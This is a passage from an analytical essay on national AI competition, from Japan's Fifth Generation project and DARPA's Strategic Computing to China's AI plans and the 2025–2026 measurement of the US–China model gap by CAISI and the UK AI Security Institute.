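The best-known warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, they argued that knowledge was becoming a source of national wealth and power and that Japan might dominate the machines that processed it. They wanted the United States to mount its own national response. A text under their names in Creative Computing's *The fifth generation* (1984) opens with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on the value of knowledge in war.

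Feigenbaum had helped invent expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He had also co-founded two companies that sold them, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. Both companies later worked on the American programme that the Japanese plan helped to justify. He may have believed the warning, but he also stood to gain if the government acted on it.

Japan's success in memory chips gave people reason to take it seriously. It was strong evidence that Japan could manufacture computers, but much weaker evidence that it could solve the main problems of AI. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within about a decade, with help from an earlier government project. Memory chips were a known product that they could learn to make better and more cheaply, whereas nobody knew how to build a computer that understood ordinary speech or reasoned well about the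 world.

Some American researchers welcomed the competition. A 1980s paper posted online by the Nautilus Institute (2012) suggests that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress in computing. It also reports almost unanimous agreement that the United States had to keep its technical lead for national security.

### How DARPA won money for Strategic Computing

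The main American government response to Japan's Fifth Generation project was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account of how it began. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman never got all the files they wanted. But they interviewed many participants and found documents in former employees' attics and garages, so they did not have to rely on the agency's own version.

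Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wrote the first proposal in September 1982. He asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, on top of existing spending, and cited competition with Japan to justify the amount. He claimed that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership" in computing. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, took the idea to Congress, where members were already worried about Japan. Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, was especially concerned about the Fifth Generation.

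But Kahn had wanted the money for other reasons. He believed that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university laboratories with more good researchers and ideas than they could afford to use. He also thought recent advances in chips, computer design and AI were ready for large investments. Many university researchers regarded him as their representative in Washington. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the founders of AI, said of Kahn's office, IPTO, that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves".

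Cooper and Kahn disagreed about how to sell the programme. Kahn compared research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders could not have described in advance what they would find. Cooper thought Congress would pay only if DARPA promised specific military uses by specific dates. Cooper largely got his way, and in *Strategic Computing*, published in October 1983, DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* notes that DARPA meant these projects to appeal to the Army, Air Force and Navy respectively.

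DARPA estimated that the first five years of its plan would cost about $600 million, beginning with $50 million in 1984 and rising to $150 million in 1986. The plan opened with battlefield problems, such as a radar that lost track of attacking aircraft when they suddenly flew off in four directions. Kahn had given Japan as the reason for the spending in his first proposal, but DARPA now presented much the same research as a solution to military problems. President Ronald Reagan was expanding the defence budget, which would have helped such a programme even without the Fifth Generation.

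Japan therefore probably had more effect on when DARPA got the money and how much it got than on what researchers did with it. DARPA would have funded research on chips, parallel computers and AI anyway, though perhaps not on this scale.

### Britain and Europe

Britain sent a delegation to the Tokyo conference, and its government then asked a committee led by John Alvey, an engineer at British Telecom, to recommend a response. The resulting Alvey Programme funded joint work by companies and universities on chips, software and AI. British AI researchers had struggled to get funding since the mathematician James Lighthill criticised their field in a 1973 report, so the Japanese plan gave them a chance to revive work they already wanted to do.

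The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, also had older origins. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had begun talks around 1980 with Europe's largest electronics companies, which were losing ground to American as well as Japanese competitors. The Fifth Generation made joint research seem more urgent, but it did not give Davignon the idea.

The table compares the four programmes. Their costs are not strictly comparable, because the British and European figures include company contributions and because the programmes covered different kinds of research.

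| Programme | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | More than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates |
| US Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion in extra spending |
| Britain's Alvey Programme | 1983–1988 | £350 million planned, including £200 million from the government |
| ESPRIT, first phase | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion European currency units (a forerunner of the euro) planned, half of it public money |

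The United States spent about two and a half times as much on Strategic Computing as Japan spent on the Fifth Generation. American companies also formed a research consortium called MCC, whose costs are not in the table. Early reports often put the planned Japanese budget at about $850 million, roughly twice what the project eventually cost.

### Results in 1992

By 1992 ICOT had built several parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors. Their peak speeds reached roughly the bottom of the target range, which was an engineering achievement. The project had also trained many young Japanese computer scientists. But it had not produced computers that could converse, translate or reason as people had expected, and Japanese manufacturers showed little interest in selling its machines. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that customers had little reason to buy special hardware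 for logic programs. The Japanese government offered ICOT's software free to anyone.

Strategic Computing ended in a similar way. Roland and Shiman conclude that it never achieved the machine intelligence DARPA had promised, though it had some remarkable technical successes. DARPA supported the Connection Machine, for example, a parallel computer with up to 65,536 simple processors. Its managers dropped the weaker parts of the programme and continued the stronger ones under the name "high performance computing". *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature.

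DARPA and ICOT both bet that parallel hardware and written rules would soon lead to intelligent machines. When two rivals pursue the same goal, each can take the other's interest as a sign that the goal is within reach. Japan's decision to fund the Fifth Generation showed that Japanese experts thought the approach was promising, but they had no special evidence that it would work. American researchers who already favoured the approach could still cite Japan's commitment as a reason to hurry.

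The Alvey Programme and ESPRIT did much to get companies and universities to work together, but they did not make European computer companies strong competitors of American and Japanese ones. The same money might have achieved less if governments had given it to companies separately. Nobody knows how much governments would have spent without the Japanese plan.

### Whether anyone set safety aside

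The Soviet scare offers almost no evidence on safety, since it produced no American crash programme. Strategic Computing is a better test because DARPA wanted machines that could fight with little human help. The programme's 1983 plan described future vehicles that could carry out reconnaissance and attack missions on their own.

DARPA knew that such machines might be unreliable. In the plan, its officials acknowledged that existing computers coped badly with surprises, and reported that commanders worried about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war, when the rules for using force might change quickly. They described defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme case, because people might have to rely almost completely on machines in a complicated and unpredictable situation.

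The officials took these problems as reasons to build more intelligent computers. Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group that opposed the plan, disagreed. They argued that AI would be least reliable in the confusion of battle and that DARPA was encouraging false confidence in it. Their objection to the military goals applied whether or not Japan was ahead. Japan's project was civilian, so fear of it could help DARPA get money for AI but does not explain why the agency wanted autonomous weapons.

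Britain still funded work on reliability despite the competition. Its Alvey Programme included research on formal methods, which use mathematics to check that software does what its designers intended. In the United States, the pressure to justify the budget had a clearer effect on DARPA's promises. Cooper wanted milestones and dates for work that Kahn thought nobody could schedule, and the finished plan committed researchers to a series of increasingly sophisticated demonstrations.

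## China's AI plan and Western forecasts, 2017–2024

On 20 July 2017, thirty-five years after Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, China's cabinet, the State Council, released a plan to lead the world in artificial intelligence. Over the next seven years, American officials, companies and researchers disagreed about how close China was to that goal. They often based their arguments on publicly visible evidence, such as the plan, counts of research papers, surveillance cameras and a very large language model.

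### The 2017 plan

According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's best by 2020 and achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025. By 2030, China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan was better evidence of China's ambition than of its ability. It claimed that China already led the world in speech and image recognition, but acknowledged that the country trailed developed countries overall and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and advanced chips.

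China's AI effort began before the government published its plan. Jeffrey Ding (2018), then a researcher at Oxford University, noted in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier, and that the central government had made AI one of its scientific "megaprojects" that February. He also argued that Beijing did not direct everything. Ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were pursuing their own interests, much as Soviet ministries had done when they built separate computer systems.

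Chinese officials may themselves have been reacting to a rival's visible move. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two professors who advised on the plan called the win a "Sputnik moment" for the Chinese government. DeepMind had built AlphaGo to play only Go, but the program also showed how powerful its learning methods were.

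### Papers, cameras and parameters

By 2014 China was producing more patents and articles than the United States on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* cited a forecast that China would soon also lead in the most-cited tenth of AI papers, and concluded that China was "laying the intellectual groundwork for a generational advantage in AI".

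Later counts were more mixed. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, counted 575,258 AI articles from China and 359,415 from the United States. But the American articles had more citations, 13.3 million to 8.8 million, or about 37 per article against 15. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so these averages may understate the quality of recent Chinese work. Paper counts are reasonable evidence that a country has many trained researchers, but they don't show whether those researchers can build the best systems.

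China's surveillance network was stronger evidence of ability than a rehearsed demonstration, because its facial recognition systems had to work every day on crowded streets. The cameras also gave Chinese companies data to improve their products. But success at recognising faces is weak evidence that a company can build a good language model, which learns mostly from text.

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, announced a language model called Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3, released a year earlier, had about a tenth as many. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* presented Wu Dao as the world's largest model of its kind. *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021), in the state newspaper Global Times, called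 it a sign of China's ambition to lead. *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony*, on the technology site Engadget, described it as "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more".

The number of parameters was a poor measure of a model's ability. The computing power needed to train a language model grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can train a model ten times larger on only a tenth as much text. The larger model may be worse as a result.

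Wu Dao's 1.75 trillion parameters were also hard to compare with GPT-3's 175 billion. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, explain that Wu Dao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the total. Ten separate models the size of GPT-3 would have the same total. They add that the way the researchers posed questions made Wu Dao look stronger in some tests than it was.

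### The warning from the National Security Commission on AI

The most influential American warning came in March 2021, three months before Wu Dao 2.0, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) sent Congress and the White House a 750-page report. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* warned that China "possesses the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" in AI within a decade if current trends continued. It also used a Cold War phrase, saying that AI was widening a "window of vulnerability" that the United States had already entered.

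NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". This description was defensible for facial recognition, but within two years it looked wrong for language models. The forecast is harder to judge because it was conditional and ran until 2031.

Many of the commissioners knew AI well but also had an interest in what the commission concluded. According to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), the 15 members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon, and the chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that they recommended that the Pentagon raise its AI spending fivefold and build closer ties with commercial AI companies.

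### Ding's index

In 2018, Ding tried to replace general impressions with numbers. He divided AI development into four drivers and estimated each country's share of the world total for each. His AI Potential Index is the unweighted average of the four shares, so a country that controlled all the world's AI would score 100.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
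| Hardware | Chip production, and funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts, and presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | Number of companies, investment in 2012–2016 and startup funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

Some people argued that China's data would outweigh its other weaknesses. Ding used the index to test this by asking how much more data would have to matter than each of the other drivers for the two countries to draw level. If *w* is the weight on data and every other driver has a weight of 1, the scores are equal when:

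20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6, so *w* = 76.1 / 14.5 ≈ 5.2

Ding reported the figure as "over four times". Either way, anyone who thought China was ahead because of its data had to believe data mattered several times as much as chips, researchers or companies.

Ding called the index a rough first estimate, and its measures were crude. For example, the number of phone users is a poor proxy for data, partly because American companies also collect data from people abroad. The index also measured resources rather than results, and a country with half the resources may build models that are much worse or nearly as good. Yet Ding described China's capabilities as about half of America's, and the Axios headline, *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018), went a little further.

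A single score also couldn't show how fast China was improving. Chinese companies received 11.3% of the world's funding for AI startups in 2016 and 48% in 2017. Ding's 2018 judgement that some rhetoric about Chinese AI was "overblown" was therefore better supported as a description of the situation at the time than as a forecast.

### Chinese models after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Chinese companies had no comparable public product. By the following March, almost every large Chinese technology company wanted its own chatbot, according to CNAS's *China’s Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* (2023). The search company Baidu presented its Ernie Bot that month with recorded examples instead of a live demonstration. Early users found that the chatbot struggled with basic mathematics and translation.

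In June 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that Chinese language models were two or three years behind the best American ones, and perhaps more. They based this on conversations with Chinese AI researchers, who had direct experience but hadn't formally measured the gap. There was other evidence too. Of the Chinese models whose chips the three could identify, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese ones. Chinese developers also had to stop their chatbots from discussing forbidden subjects. One chief executive joked that the chatbots couldn't count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

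The three also wanted to show that fear of China was no reason for the United States to avoid regulating AI, and they compared that fear with the bomber and missile gaps. Their view of the state of Chinese language models in 2023 was much more accurate than that of people who had taken Wu Dao's size as a sign that China was leading in AI.

They were less successful in judging how quickly China could catch up. They likened Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. But a cyclist in a slipstream can also stay close at little cost. A rival's frontier lag is the number of months between a leading model's release and the rival's release of one that performs equally well. Estimates of China's lag varied widely in 2024:

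- In February, industry insiders interviewed by The New York Times put it at a year or more.
- In April, Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said it was at least two years.
- By June, some analysts thought Ernie Bot and another Chinese model, GLM-4, had matched GPT-4 on certain measures. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about 15 months earlier.

These were opinions about different models, and developers could choose flattering tests. In 2023, for instance, Baidu said that a new version of Ernie had beaten GPT-4 on more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, but the model did worse than GPT-4 on a test from a group of American universities.

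The gap then narrowed faster than Toner, Xiao and Ding's phrase "years, not months" would suggest. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that o1 showed competitors the method would work, even though OpenAI revealed little about how it had built the model. Soviet physicists had a similar advantage after 1945 because they knew an atomic bomb was possible.

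Ding meanwhile argued in China Leadership Monitor that observers worried too much about which country would make the next breakthrough. AI can be useful in almost every industry, so he thought it mattered more how well a country spread it through its economy.

### A proposed Manhattan Project for AGI

The USCC's annual report to Congress, published on 19 November 2024, had as its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental tasks. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the Pentagon give AI supplies its top priority rating.

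The report's chapter on technology found that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and it described censorship rules that might hold Chinese models back. Among China's strengths, it listed about 50 companies developing AI models and a growing share of the world's top 2% of AI researchers working in China, up from under 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022. None of this showed that China was racing towards AGI or had a programme to build it.

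The closest thing to a national project was a network of data centres, many of them in China's western provinces, where energy is cheap. By June 2024 the government had invested about $6.2 billion in it, and companies and other sources had added more than $28.4 billion. Planners wanted to share computing power among many users across the country, whereas an American-style AGI project would more likely concentrate the best chips in a few places to train very large models.

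Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, defended the recommendation in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. Someone could accept this argument about the stakes without believing that China had started a race. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, went further and told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

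The journalist Garrison Lovely replied on the day of publication in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a few mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He also converted the 2017 plan's 2030 target for China's core AI industry to about $190 billion in 2024 dollars, while an ordinary market forecast already put the Chinese AI market at $155 billion by then. He read the plan as aiming for industrial growth rather than a technology that would overturn the balance of power.

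Lovely also listed technical mistakes, including references to a non-existent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as a model. These suggest careless editing but have little bearing on what China was doing. The 2017 plan is also weak evidence of Chinese intentions in 2024, since ChatGPT had changed many people's views of AI by then. Lovely's main point, which still holds, was that a commission proposing an emergency national programme should have shown its evidence. He did not claim to know that China wasn't racing.

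The commission worked from a public hearing, expert advice and open sources, so it might have missed a secret programme. But an AGI project would probably be harder to hide than the small uranium plant that Frisch and Peierls imagined, because it would need huge numbers of scarce chips and a lot of electricity.

Lovely published his article with a comment from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who concluded, "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project. There is no race." Gwern relayed the physicist Steve Hsu's account of meetings with Chinese investors, officials and researchers. Hsu had found no interest in an AI arms race. Many of the people he met were confident that China could let the Americans take the risks, copy what worked and sell it more cheaply.

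The account is second-hand, and the people Hsu met might not have known about a secret programme. But Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, so he was less likely to overlook signs of a race than someone who had always doubted China's ability. That makes his report better evidence than the same report from a sceptic.

Gwern also asked what the United States would do after winning. If it built AGI a year before China could, Chinese leaders would know that AGI was possible and start a crash programme of their own. The United States would then have about a year to sabotage that programme, threaten war, make a deal or do nothing. Gwern thought supporters of a race had no plan for that year, and that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced the same question once they knew Germany had no bomb. Someone who expects AGI to improve itself very quickly might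 reply that a year would be enough to make the lead permanent, but the commission's recommendation did not settle that question.

### How companies used the race

AI companies had been warning the US government about China for years. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China. He asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

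Other companies used the argument to resist rules or win contracts. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website saying that a proposed California safety law would "let China take the lead on AI". The data company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and in January 2025 its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan that year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response, including in every policy proposal.

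Some of the claims were wrong. Schmidt said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation", but by 2023 China had some of the world's most demanding rules for chatbots. The USCC reports that developers had to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and give the authorities a list of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the models would refuse to answer.

Companies also drew opposite conclusions from the race with China. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America would win by selling its technology widely. The race was evidently a useful argument in Washington whatever a company wanted. This doesn't show that the companies were insincere or that they decided government policy. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in 2022 at Nvidia's expense, and officials with backgrounds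 in research institutes did much of the work. Several of them had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Toner also worked.

Transformer is not disinterested either. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic that has also funded research on the dangers of AI.

The companies' best argument is that the competition is real even if China has no Manhattan Project for AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. China could do that without a government crash programme, and the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. An essay in American Affairs calls China America's only peer in AI and points out that DeepSeek had already taken Americans by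 surprise. Even some critics of the idea of an AI race accept part of this argument. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin calls the competition real but doubts that it is a race to a finishing line.

Chinese policy since 2024 fits Graylin's description better than Helberg's. The government's "AI+" plan focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI" and suggests a superhuman machine less than "AGI" does.

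The USCC has since paid more attention to this kind of competition. In March 2026 it published *Two Loops*, a staff paper about Chinese models that anyone can download and their use in factories. *Two Loops* warns that China could gain an advantage from the data those factories produce, even if American export controls keep it from getting the best chips.

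## DeepSeek, Kimi and the measured gap, 2025–2026

Before 2025, foreign observers mostly judged Chinese AI by plans, paper counts, parameter totals and the scores developers chose to publish. In January 2025 and again in July 2026, Chinese companies surprised investors and politicians with models that came close to the best American ones on well-known tests. Both were open-weight models, which anyone could download and run. This made it easier for outsiders to test Chinese models on tasks the developers had not chosen, and American and British government bodies began to do so.

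### DeepSeek R1 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, it reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek reported scores close to o1's in mathematics and programming, and charged users far less than OpenAI did.

A figure of $5.6 million drew the most attention. DeepSeek had published it a month earlier as the cost of training V3, the model from which it made R1. The company calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Many commentators still compared it with the whole budgets of American laboratories, which made DeepSeek look far more efficient than the evidence supported.

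Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, cutting the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors feared that cheap models would reduce demand for its chips. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. American technology shares began rising again after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced billions of dollars in investments, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal story.

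Some of the surprise was justified, because R1 also showed that some well-informed people had underestimated Chinese models. They had recently put these models at least two years behind, but R1 appeared only four months after o1. Even if DeepSeek had prepared mainly for the kinds of test it reported, a company two years behind would have been unlikely to do so well.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, later measured how uneven R1 was. The table gives some of the percentages CAISI published in December 2025.

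| Test | R1, January 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1, August 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so the table exaggerates how far behind DeepSeek was in January. R1 was nearly as good as GPT-5 at answering exam questions but much worse at longer practical tasks, so anyone who looked only at the exam questions would have overestimated DeepSeek. But dismissing R1 because it was bad at repairing software would soon have proved wrong, since DeepSeek's score on that test had more than doubled by August.

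### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the company's blog, Kimi. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports Moonshot's claims that K3 was the world's largest open-weight model and approached the performance of Fable, a leading model from Anthropic.

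K3 came first in the evaluation company Arena's ranking of models that build web pages. It scored 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a Chinese review, 凤凰网's *Kimi K3实测* (2026). Arena asks people to choose between two models' answers. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 48-point lead means that people would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

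K3 did less well on broader tests. In Moonshot's own results, it scored slightly below both American models overall. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, gave K3 a score of 57, close to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 about three months earlier.

Many people in Washington thought the gap was now smaller than that. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes a perceived American lead of three years or more in 2022, which shrank to months with R1 and "seemingly" to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) went further and said that K3 had "all but erased" the lead. But Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise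 Institute, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

Share prices fell around the world on 17 July, by 6.5% in Taipei and 4% in Tokyo. Choe (2026), in *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*, named K3 as one cause but noted that chip shares had already been under pressure for weeks. Van Doorn (2026), in *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*, reports that an index of American-listed chip companies fell 1.6% that day and 18.2% over the month to date. The index had already lost about 17% before that Friday, so K3 probably explains only a small part of the month's fall. The index had doubled in the first half of the year.

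### How CAISI compares models

CAISI's method borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It treats AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The more its ability exceeds the difficulty, the closer the probability comes to 1.

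CAISI can't observe a model's ability (θ) or a task's difficulty (δ) directly, so it finds the values that best fit a large table of successes and failures. If weak models often solve a task, it gets a low difficulty, and success on it adds little to the estimate of a strong model's ability. The method can also compare models that have not all taken the same tests. To assess DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

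CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CAISI (2026) gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, so their odds differ by a factor of about 14:

10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 can do better by at most one percentage point, so easy tests can hide a large difference in ability.

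Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true factor is probably between 11 and 18. This factor applies to single tasks, and the difference between average scores on a benchmark is usually smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about 4.4 times V4 Pro's. Most benchmarks include some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that both nearly always fail, which brings their averages closer.

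CAISI converts a score into a frontier lag by finding the date when the best American model was equally capable. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The best American score had risen by roughly 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that pace, an error of 28 points would change the lag by only about two weeks, while the choice of tests can change it by months.

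### Different tests, different lags

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In its technical report on V4, DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months. CAISI estimated the lag at eight months, using a set of benchmarks it had committed to before seeing the results.

Two of CAISI's benchmarks were held-out, meaning their questions were not public, so a developer could not easily train on them. V4 Pro did much worse on these than on familiar tests. It scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, against 79% for Opus 4.6, and it beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. But it scored 44% against Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private software test, and 46% against Opus 4.6's 63% on the private version of ARC-AGI-2.

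DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on material close to the public questions, or chosen to report tests on which the model did well. The tests also measure different skills, since PortBench involves rewriting a whole program in another programming language, while SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing a particular fault. V4 Pro may have been worse at rewriting programs, in which case the lower score would not be evidence of how DeepSeek had prepared.

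CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and did significantly worse on that benchmark than the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

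CAISI's two figures are weak evidence of whether Chinese developers narrowed the gap between April and June. The GLM-5.2 assessment lists no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed badly. GLM-5.2 also scored within two percentage points of V4 Pro on both software tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a longer record of comparable measurements, though only for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models of January to September 2025 trailed the closed American models by 6 to 10 months, while GLM-5.2 trailed by 4 to 7 months. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also had them attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. That attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Open-weight models did relatively worse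 on it, though AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks.

The table shows how the estimated lag depends on who chose the test and what it measured.

| Model | Tests | American models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five areas | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
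| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all areas | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

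Open-weight models can trail by fewer months yet be further behind in ability if the leading models improve faster. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured in AI models, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It warned that its lag estimates do not predict whether open-weight models will soon match those jumps.

### Official tests of Kimi K3

A week after K3's release, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the strongest American models. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the top American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best two models did so six and seven times.

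K3 did worst at the hardest part of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, but K3 never did.

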